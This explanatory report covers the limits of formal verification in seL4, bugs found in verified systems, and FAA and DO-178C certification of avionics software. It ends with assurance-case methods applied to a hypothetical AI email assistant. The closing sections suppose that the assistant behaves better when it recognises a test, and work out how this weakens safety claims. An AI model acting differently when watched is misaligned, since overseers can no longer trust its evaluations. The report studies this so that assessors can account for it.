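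The mechanism works in tests, but the proof is unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) reported in September that work on the abstract model was still in progress and that the proof for the C code would follow. The team first had the specification record every memory address the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some. The team now uses a fixed set of permitted addresses and tries to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside it. Its research group, Trustworthy Systems, says this has removed the main cause of the breakages.

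The refinement proofs connect the specification to the C code through an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell. Liang (2025) points out in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that two programs can behave identically and still touch different addresses. The existing proofs therefore don't carry a timing guarantee from the specification to the C code, and the team has to extend them.

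If the project succeeds, it will replace the false assumption with one that may be true, namely that the hardware resets or divides everything it is supposed to. This would apply only to chips with the new features. Until then, the developers have to manage timing leaks through measurement and careful design.

### Which version has which proof

A copy of seL4 built for a particular device may not be verified, because the proofs apply only to listed configurations, each a combination of processor type, hardware platform and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's list with two newer results from its *seL4 News*: the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. That version is for systems such as cars, where vital and less vital programs share a processor.

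| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, IMX8MM board | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 32-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
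| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

Small configuration changes can produce a kernel that the proof does not cover. The verified x86 configuration leaves out the "fast path", a quicker route through the kernel for common operations, so a user who switches it on for speed no longer has the verified kernel. The proof also does not cover running the kernel on several processor cores. Until version 16.0.0, one setting for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode had different defaults in ordinary releases and verification builds, so a user who accepted every default ran a kernel slightly different from the verified one.

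A configuration that is not on the verified list keeps the kernel's design and much of its code, and the seL4 Foundation reports fewer defects in unverified configurations than in normal software. But the user loses the guarantee, and some of the defects have been severe. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in an unverified multicore configuration caused by a null pointer, a common programming error that functional correctness rules out. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had been present since version 4.0.0, again only in unverified x86 configurations. The worst case came in version 16.0.0. On some x86 systems, a malicious guest and the program managing it could together run code of their choice inside the kernel, which would give them control of the whole system.

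A system can run a verified configuration and still be insecure. The integrity theorem holds only if the designer has not given isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the scheduler keeps apart, not between every pair of threads. For some configurations, the developers offer a verified program that sets up the system to match a written description of which components may access what, but the program cannot check that the description is what the designer wanted.

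### Where the faults turned up

The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations.

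This record makes the proof look better than it should, for two reasons. It counts only departures from the specification, so it would not include the read-only flaw that Klein and colleagues found. People also tend to look for bugs where they expect them. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues. Such an audit cannot find faults in the verified code. Searches by outsiders that included the verified parts are better evidence.

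*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and tested it with lost, duplicated and reordered network messages. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although such protocols are hard to get right and those in mature unverified systems have many bugs.

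Most of the shim bugs came from simple misunderstandings. Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would always return a complete request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's servers applied duplicated messages twice, so a user could see a reply without the request that prompted it. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer.

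The specification bug in IronFleet is more worrying because the checker could not have caught it. The code carried out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, replying that they had known of the omission, and added a comment to the code to make it clear.

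One of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build system, which stopped reading after the verifier's first message and missed a later one saying that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The seL4 developers also list a correct prover among their assumptions, but consider an error there unlikely. Their prover, Isabelle, relies on a small core of trusted code, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The IronFleet bug, however, was in the software around the prover, so a small trusted core would not have prevented it.

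Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, and they excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Yang and colleagues studied compilers and did far more testing. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which has a proof that it translates programs correctly.

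Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not then cover. Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model didn't limit the size of a certain number, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, would reject such instructions, and it did. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. They found no bugs in the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges a program to make it faster, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part, which Csmith was designed to test.

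CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. According to a response posted under Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith later found milder bugs, missing cases that made the last stage of the compiler stop with an internal error. These bugs don't contradict the proof, which covers the code CompCert produces but doesn't guarantee that it will produce any.

Both studies support the seL4 developers' advice, but some of the assumptions that failed were ones people had made without noticing. For example, one of Verdi's crashes came from running out of stack memory, which the proof did not consider. The seL4 page calls its list exhaustive, and a list that has survived years of outside scrutiny deserves more trust than a new one. But the entry on virtual memory shows that completeness depends on people, at least for that entry.

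The interfaces that contained the bugs typically amounted to a few hundred lines, so Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed only at those interfaces, which caught 13 of the 16 bugs. They also suggest damaging the code on purpose to see whether verification fails. If it doesn't, the specification is probably missing something.

### When users hear "proved secure"

A published list of exclusions doesn't help people who never read it, and the project's own publicity makes it more likely that they won't. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* advertises "0 violations of verified properties" since 2009 and describes confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised information flows, with no exception for timing in that line. The Foundation's page about the proofs quotes Yang and colleagues on the absence of bugs in the middle of CompCert, but not on the wrong code produced by its front end.

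Businesses that build on the kernel can overstate the claim further. The Foundation's news page describes a cloud hosting platform on seL4 as providing "a mathematical proof of isolation between customer workloads". Customers who share a processor with strangers are the most exposed to timing channels. Unless the platform blocks those channels by other means, these customers could easily expect more isolation than anyone has proved.

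Andronick, a member of the seL4 project, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that inappropriate claims about verification could have serious consequences in real systems, and describes four mistakes that users make. They think that any download of seL4 is verified, that a verified kernel makes the whole system secure, and that "verified" means free of bugs. They also trust the word when other vendors use it, though some of those vendors may have checked only for errors such as division by zero.

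Putting the limits where users have to make a choice probably helps more than putting them in talks and web pages, which reach people who are already paying attention. The configuration files for verified builds have "verified" in their names, and the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* gives each platform a status from "Unverified" to "Verified". These labels still need care, because "Verified" means that all the proofs for the platform are complete, and the confidentiality proof among them leaves out timing. The announcement for 64-bit Arm is better because it links to the assumptions in the same sentence that states the result.

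The release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 state which configurations each security fault affects. If a verified configuration is affected, they also name the assumption that failed. An engineer who has never read the assumptions page can learn from the entry on the cache fault that the proof did not cover cache maintenance, but only after someone has found the bug.

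## How certified avionics treats software failure it cannot measure

Very little airliner software has a machine-checked proof like seL4's, yet under US rules the worst failures of an aircraft's systems should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot confirm that rate for software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks developers to follow a demanding process rather than to provide a software failure rate. It also asks designers to arrange the aircraft so that one faulty part cannot destroy it.

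### One in a billion, and no single failure

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for airliners sorts failure conditions, meaning the effects of failures on an aircraft and the people aboard, by severity. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. The average probability of such a condition is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which might add significantly to the crew's workload.

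The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The hundred was assumed for convenience. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that some aircraft types now run to thousands of airplanes, which fly more hours over longer lives than the usual justifications of the limit assume. If 5,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 36 per cent chance of occurring at least once, which hardly fits the limit's description in words.

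The FAA treats the number as an aid to judgement. It says that meeting the number is some evidence in a design's favour but not necessarily enough, and that the calculation does not suffice if experience shows the failure can occur.

For hardware, the calculation can be simple. Suppose an airplane loses a vital function only if two pumps fail during the same one-hour flight, and each pump fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. If both pumps draw fluid from the same tank, one leak can disable both, and the multiplication is wrong. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

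Designers must also assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. The circular exempts only failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say could not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to make that judgement. The single-failure requirement protects passengers against errors in estimated failure rates. If an engineer estimates that a valve fails once in a trillion hours and the true rate is a thousand times higher, the airplane should still survive the failure.

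### What the rules do without a number

Manufacturers have traditionally found design errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. For these systems it accepts development assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous the activities must be. An earlier version of the FAA's circular, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), gave as the reason that it was not feasible to assess how many software errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing.

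The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify errors by pilots or mechanics either. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure must check that the airplane will alert them, that they will recognise the alert and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists review this, using simulator or flight tests if the situation is complex. If the crew can recognise the failure and responding doesn't take too much work, the analysis may assume they will respond correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task.

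The FAA rejects a probability for crew error because nobody can estimate it well, but oddly, once the review is over, the analysis proceeds as if that probability were zero. The validity of the analysis then depends on how realistic the review was.

The FAA exempts certain requirements for escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability rule, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that it could not define scenarios in which to calculate the probability of failure. It prescribes design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A slide installation, for example, has to deploy and inflate five times in a row without failure. Statistically, five successes only show that the failure rate is below about 45 per cent, so the test is a practical check that doesn't establish high reliability.

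The regulations require that a single brake failure no more than double the distance the airplane needs to stop. A manufacturer that meets this limit need not analyse how often such failures happen or under what circumstances.

Manufacturers must also identify and justify the assumptions and data behind any safety analysis. If they cannot validate something the result depends on, the FAA tells them to add a safety margin to the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion holds across the range of uncertainty. They can relax the margin later using data from the airplane's service.

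### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA issued in December 2011. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The table also gives the numbers for the previous version, DO-178B.

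| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective might be that the requirements are accurate and consistent, or that the tests cover every requirement. The standard leaves the choice of method largely to the developer but requires people other than the author to check some of the work. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, counts 33 objectives that require this independent check at level A and 8 at level C. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European regulator's guidance on the standard, applicants should satisfy every objective for their level, so a developer cannot make up for a missed objective by doing well on another.

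Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the panels that help an airplane stay on the runway after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling, or if the pilot pulls a lever. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

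| Wheels on ground | Engines idling | Lever pulled | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Up |
| No | Yes | No | Down |
| Yes | No | No | Down |
| Yes | No | Yes | Up |

The first two tests differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the engines, and the last two only in the lever. A decision with 20 conditions would need at least 21 tests, compared with about a million to try every combination.

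Developers write these tests from the requirements but measure how much of the code they cover. Rushby explains that, besides ensuring thorough testing, this requires the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests derived from vaguer ones would miss some branches. The measurement also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

Traceability, which links each requirement to its code and tests in both directions, serves a similar purpose. Developers sometimes have to add a requirement that does not come from the aircraft's system requirements, such as how often a program should check a sensor. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its own engineers, says that developers should explain why each such requirement exists and pass it to the people responsible for system safety. Someone who knows how the airplane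 flies may notice a problem that a programmer would miss.

At the end, the developer writes a Software Accomplishment Summary, which tells the authorities how the software complies with the agreed plan. It includes open problem reports, which cover known problems that the developer has not fixed. For each one, the summary describes the problem and any effect on safety or operation, and explains why leaving it open is acceptable. For example, the developer might leave open a fault that makes a display briefly show the wrong colour after a restart. The summary covers only problems that someone has found, so the list could be short because the software is good or because the search was poor.

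### Why a level is not a failure rate

DO-178C states that developing software to a particular level does not assign it a failure rate. Safety analysts therefore cannot take a rate from the level and use it as they would a pump's measured failure rate.

Many people still read the levels as failure rates. A table by Rapita Systems has a "Failure rate" column that gives 10⁻⁹ for level A, 10⁻⁷ for level B and 10⁻⁵ for level C. These are the FAA's limits for the corresponding failure conditions in the airplane's systems as installed. Nobody has measured them for the software. Rapita Systems' own *Introduction to DO-178C* says there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors.

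The difference matters when an analyst calculates the probability of a failure condition. Suppose three computers perform the same function, any one of them can perform it alone, and each has a hardware failure once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that the hardware of all three fails in the same hour is 10⁻¹². But if the computers run the same program, one software fault can disable all three at once. If the analyst leaves the software out, the calculated probability of losing the function is valid only if the software works.

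In practice, leaving software out of a calculation gives it a failure rate of zero. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2024) objected that if the specified rate is zero, software can never count as the cause of a failure, and the zero becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is a real risk if investigators also rely on the analysis. Stating the assumption next to the result would help readers see that 10⁻¹² is not a measurement of the whole system.

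### Replacing tests with proof

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof if they show that the proof does the same job. According to Rushby, the mathematical model must be a conservative representation of the software, and the method of analysis must be sound. Such an analysis may report a fault that does not exist, but it must not miss one of the kind it looks for. For instance, if a program divides by a number between 1 and 10, a conservative model might let the number range from 0 to 10. The analysis would then raise a false alarm about division by zero, which an engineer would have to investigate. A model that covered only 1 to 5 would be unacceptable because it could hide a real fault.

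Developers must also describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, including those about the computer that will run the software. An aircraft developer has to persuade a regulator that these assumptions hold for a particular product, while seL4's developers publish a similar list but leave much of the work of showing that the assumptions hold to whoever builds a system on the kernel. DO-333 still requires some testing on the real hardware, since a proof about a model does not show that the model matches the machine.

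To drop the coverage tests, a developer must do more than prove that the code meets its requirements. Such a proof would replace thorough testing but might not reveal missing requirements or unwanted code, so DO-333 also requires evidence that the requirements are complete and the program contains nothing extra. The developer must use the supplement with the main standard, and EASA expects the certification plan to state which objectives from each document apply to which parts of the software.

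### Partitioning and guards

Older airliners gave each major function its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send wrong data to the system that manages the route, but it could not stop that system from calculating. Modern aircraft often run many functions on shared computers. Rushby explains that the operating system and the network must therefore keep the functions apart, even when the hardware develops a fault. This separation, called partitioning, gives each program its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so that a crash in one does not corrupt or delay another.

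Partitioning lets developers put most of their effort into the flight controls and the mechanism that separates them from less critical software. Otherwise, a program that shows passengers a map might need the same assurance as the flight controls running beside it. The separating mechanism needs strong assurance too. Where airlines may modify some of the software themselves, the FAA requires the protection around the unmodifiable part to be assured to the same level as that part. Configuration is another weak point. Rushby notes that the configuration files for one of these shared platforms can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

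Partitioning does not check whether the data one program sends to another are sensible, so DO-178C also expects software at a higher level to protect itself against wrong inputs from software at a lower level.

A guard, which aviation engineers usually call a monitor, checks what a less trusted component does. For example, if a complicated program pumps fuel between tanks, the guard could be a short program that compares the weight of fuel on each side and raises an alarm if the difference becomes dangerous. After an alarm, other systems would ignore the pumping program. The guard turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is usually easier to handle. But a false alarm can shut down a program that was working correctly, and losing the function may be dangerous too.

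The guard should check the condition that keeps the airplane safe, in this case the balance of fuel, rather than whether the program follows its detailed requirements. If those requirements are wrong, a guard based on them will not catch the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region of safe operation and using a guard to keep the system inside it. This works well when engineers can describe the region simply and measure whether the system is in it.

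Guards also need trustworthy inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. The software used a poor method to filter false spikes out of the readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's main flight control software came in several different versions, but the filtering software did not, and bad data could get past it. A guard that relied on the same filtered data could have gone wrong as well.

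Designers can sometimes limit the effects of a component without understanding everything inside it. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts sudden, dangerous changes in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of its predictions, and engineers can plan for each. This would be much harder for a general-purpose program that controls many other systems, because nobody could list its possible failures so briefly.

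### The objection that process does not show safety

One objection to DO-178C is that a developer can follow every step and still produce dangerous software. Its objectives concern whether the software is correct, while the safety rule limits how often failures may occur. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since the standard just requires more evidence of correctness at the higher levels. The limit for catastrophic conditions (level A) is a hundred times stricter than for hazardous ones (level B), but level A adds only two objectives. The standard doesn't explain why those two, along with more independent checks, should make failures a hundred times rarer.

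How a team works is also weak evidence about any particular program. Littlewood and Rushby note that some methods improve software on average, but that engineers know very little about the size of the improvement, and generally nothing about how much a method contributed to a given system. This objection applies less to the parts of DO-178C that examine the product, because test results and code reviews are evidence about the program itself, though they do not give a failure rate.

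Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. That impressive record counts in the standard's favour, but DO-178C's predecessors may not deserve all the credit. Rushby also mentions experienced companies with a strong safety culture, careful accident investigations, and new generations of aircraft that arrive only every 10 or 20 years and resemble the old ones. FAA-approved specialists employed by the manufacturers do much of the oversight. They know the products well but have a conflict of interest.

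Some of these conditions may be disappearing. Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to less experienced companies and supervising them less closely. Some of the faults behind incidents were so glaring that he wondered how the software had passed the standard. If the good record depends on habits that the standard does not mention, another industry could adopt all 71 objectives and get worse results.

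### The probability that software has no faults

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to connect evidence of correctness with a failure rate. They call software perfect if it will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfect software can still have minor faults. A correct program, meaning one that meets its requirements exactly, is imperfect if those requirements lead to a crash.

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can judge how likely it is. All the risk comes from the possibility that the program has a critical fault, so

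P(failure) ≤ (1 − P(fault-free)) × P(failure if faulty).

Suppose a reactor's shutdown software may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor gives no credit for the way it was developed, the first factor, the probability that the software has a fault, is 1. Testing alone then has to support the whole figure, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the development work makes the assessor 90 per cent confident that the software is fault-free, the first factor is 0.1. Testing then only has to support a failure rate of one in 100, which takes about 300 trials without a failure.

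Aviation puts all the weight on the first factor. Rushby describes certification as assuming that faulty software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹, the chance that the software is faulty would then have to be one in a billion. He doubts that the standard achieves anything like this. Software had contributed to several incidents after far fewer than a billion hours of use, so he put the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He thought that the extensive testing of whole aircraft might limit the second factor to one in 1,000. That would put the chance of a fault at about one in 10,000:

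10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

These estimates are rough, and Rushby admits to taking shortcuts, but they show how much the answer depends on assumptions about the testing.

The target seems less extreme over the whole life of a fleet. If a type of aircraft flies 10 million hours in total, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a one in 100 chance of at least one failure. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the software is fault-free can make the same claim. But faulty software may fail many times, so the two claims are equivalent only if somebody grounds the fleet or fixes the fault after the first failure. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

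The inequality follows from basic probability, so any weakness lies in the numbers people put into it. No test measures the probability that a program is fault-free. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. That can help, but a track record alone needs to be very long. By the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for a run of successes, it would take about 10,000 fault-free products to reduce the chance of a fault in the next one to one in 10,000.

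Assessors can also underestimate the risk by estimating the two factors separately and multiplying them. Suppose a program is equally likely to come from a good team or a poor one. The good team's programs have a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and the faulty ones fail once in 1,000 demands. The poor team's programs have a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, and the faulty ones fail once in ten demands. The average chance of a fault is 10.5 per cent and the average of the two failure rates is 5.05 per cent, which multiply to about 0.5 per cent. The true probability of failure on a demand is about 1 per cent, because the poor team's programs are both more likely to be faulty and more likely to fail when they are.

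The argument is more convincing for a simple backup than for a large program. Littlewood and Rushby developed it partly with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant in mind. The plant's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the regulator's target was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. A much simpler, hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. If the main system meets its target and there is a one in 100 chance that the backup has a critical fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The failure rates of two ordinary programs can't be multiplied this way, since both may fail on the same difficult inputs. The multiplication works here because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the input, and the calculation cautiously assumes that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does.

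Both systems could still share a mistake, such as a wrong idea of when the reactor is in danger. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a fixed amount C to the bound, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. This brings the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the backup ten times less likely to be faulty reduces the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and no improvement to either system can bring it below 10⁻⁵. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may fail, but too rarely to matter in practice. This relaxes the requirement on the backup, but shared mistakes remain a problem.

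### Wrong requirements and the 737 MAX

Verifying code against its requirements gives limited assurance because the requirements may be wrong. If there is a one in 100 chance that they contain a deadly mistake, the program can be at most 99 per cent likely to be perfect, however thoroughly the code is checked against them.

In the accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the requirements were faulty and verification did not fail, which suggests that the danger lies in the requirements. Rushby had earlier reached a similar conclusion about software failures in flight, based on incident reports and anecdotal evidence. Companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders cannot tell how many coding errors verification caught before they could do harm. The accident record is a good reason to put more effort into requirements, but it doesn't show that aviation needs less verification.

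The 737 MAX shows how a wrong assumption can pass through the whole certification process. One faulty sensor could make the MCAS software push the nose down. The rules forbid a single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, but Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as less severe. That classification relied on pilots quickly recognising the problem and correcting it with a procedure they already knew. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

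The severity of a failure determines how much redundancy, analysis and software assurance a system needs. Boeing underestimated the severity, so developers could meet every objective based on that estimate without discovering the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor "were not dealt with". They add that failures of this kind may also involve the hazard analysis or the organisation.

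After the crashes, Congress passed a law instructing the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and its 2024 circular follows that instruction. Under the circular, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing, and consult specialists about whether the expected response is realistic. The circular still does not call for an estimate of the probability that the crew will respond correctly.

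## How an assurance argument records doubts and remaining risk

Most doubts about a frontier model are vaguer than the known faults in an aviation developer's open problem reports. For example, nobody can rule out that the email assistant behaves better when it recognises a test, even if nobody has seen it do so. Engineers can record such a doubt in several ways in an assurance case, which is the same kind of argument as a safety case but can concern any critical property, such as security. Their choice affects how much work the doubt creates and who has to do it.

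### Six ways to mark what is missing

Suppose the developer claims that the assistant makes a payment without the user's confirmation on fewer than 1 in 1,000 errands. In a test of 10,000 simulated errands, the assistant made no such payments. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10,000, well below the claimed limit. The table shows six ways to record what this argument leaves unresolved.

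| Device | What it is | In the assistant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Information that fixes what a claim means and where it applies | Version 4 of the assistant, running errands in English |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on and does not establish | The model behaves in simulated errands as it does in real ones |
| Undeveloped claim | A claim whose supporting argument the authors have left out | The test software notices every unconfirmed payment |
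| Caveat | A qualification on a result or a piece of evidence | The simulated bank never went offline during the test |
| Defeater | A recorded doubt which, if true, would undermine part of the argument | The model recognised some errands as tests and behaved better in them |
| Residual risk | Risk that remains after all measures and that someone with authority must accept or refuse | A user could lose up to £200, the daily limit, before noticing |

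Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing assurance arguments developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, has symbols for several kinds of doubt. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses rectangles for claims and circles for references to evidence. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, and a hollow diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped. A dashed arrow represents a challenge, and a cross shows that the challenge has succeeded. Authors can write caveats as ordinary text. A challenge left in a finished diagram may represent a doubt that someone has accepted.

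Context limits what the developer is claiming, so an unconfirmed payment during an errand in Welsh would not refute this claim. If an assumption is false, the claim still covers the same cases but loses its support. An undeveloped claim also lacks support, but the diamond marks it as needing an argument. An assumption can stay unsupported even in a finished case.

In GSN, an assumption applies to everything beneath the point where it attaches, so the whole case can depend on one assumption near the top. The standard gives the example of an argument that deals with every hazard on a list, assuming that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. A reviewer could approve every branch of that argument without considering the hardest question, which is whether the list leaves any hazards out.

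### From assumption to defeater

If the authors record "the model behaves in simulated errands as it does in real ones" as an assumption, they can finish the safety case without showing that it is true. The reviewer checks that the assumption sounds reasonable, then treats it as true when judging the rest of the argument. A diligent reviewer may ask for evidence, but the notation doesn't require the authors to provide any.

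Written as a defeater, the same doubt becomes the claim "the model recognised some errands as tests and behaved better in them", and someone has to respond to it. In a worked example in the GSN standard, the challenged part of the argument counts as defeated until someone defeats the challenge. The standard also allows processes that treat the challenge as an open question.

The reviewer must first identify which part of the argument the doubt affects. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge how it is used. In this case, the assistant's test record is accurate, and the doubt concerns the step from that record to a claim about real errands.

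Next, the reviewer needs evidence. Suppose the testers search the model's written reasoning and find that the model treated 4,000 of the 10,000 errands as tests. Discarding those leaves 6,000 errands and raises the upper bound to 5 in 10,000, which is still low enough to support the claim. If the model had recognised 8,000, the bound would be 15 in 10,000, which is too high. Neither calculation is conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the errands it recognised may have been the riskiest ones. The reviewer must judge how much doubt remains and whether somebody with authority is willing to accept it.

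A successful challenge does not always invalidate the whole case. If a guard blocks every payment that the user has not confirmed, the guard alone might be enough to support the claim. The standard leaves such decisions to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons.

Some assumptions would fail this treatment at once. For example, seL4's developers know that the timing assumption on their list is false, so recording it as a defeater would force them to narrow the claim or find someone to accept the risk.

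### How Assurance 2.0 works

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method that requires defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that existing assurance cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for others, such as autonomous systems that use machine learning.

Assurance 2.0 calls for each step in the argument to be deductive, which means that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose the developer shows that the rate of unconfirmed payments is below one in 1,000 for errands that users type in, and also for errands that arrive by email. This proves that the overall rate is below one in 1,000 only if every errand arrives in one of these two ways. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state that condition as a side-claim and support it. If a calendar invitation can also start an errand, the side-claim is false, and a reviewer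 can challenge it directly. A developer who cannot make a step deductive must flag it and treat it with special care.

The method also separates what a team measured from the useful claim it draws from the measurement. For the assistant, the measured claim is "10,000 simulated errands produced no unconfirmed payments", and the useful claim is "real errands will produce fewer than one in 1,000". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of why the test predicts real use. Bloomfield and Rushby write that AI evaluation lacks such theories, and that its usual methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, give very low confidence.

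They recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to belief in the useful claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. One measure they suggest, for a claim C and evidence E, is

log [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)].

For example, a good assistant might make an unconfirmed payment once in 100,000 errands, and a bad one once in 1,000. The good one has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test errands without making one, and the bad one about a 0.0045 per cent chance. A clean test is therefore about 20,000 times as likely with the good assistant. But if there is a one in ten chance that the bad assistant would recognise the tests and behave perfectly throughout, its chance of a clean test rises to about 10 per cent, and the ratio drops to about 9. Running more simulated errands would not raise the ratio.

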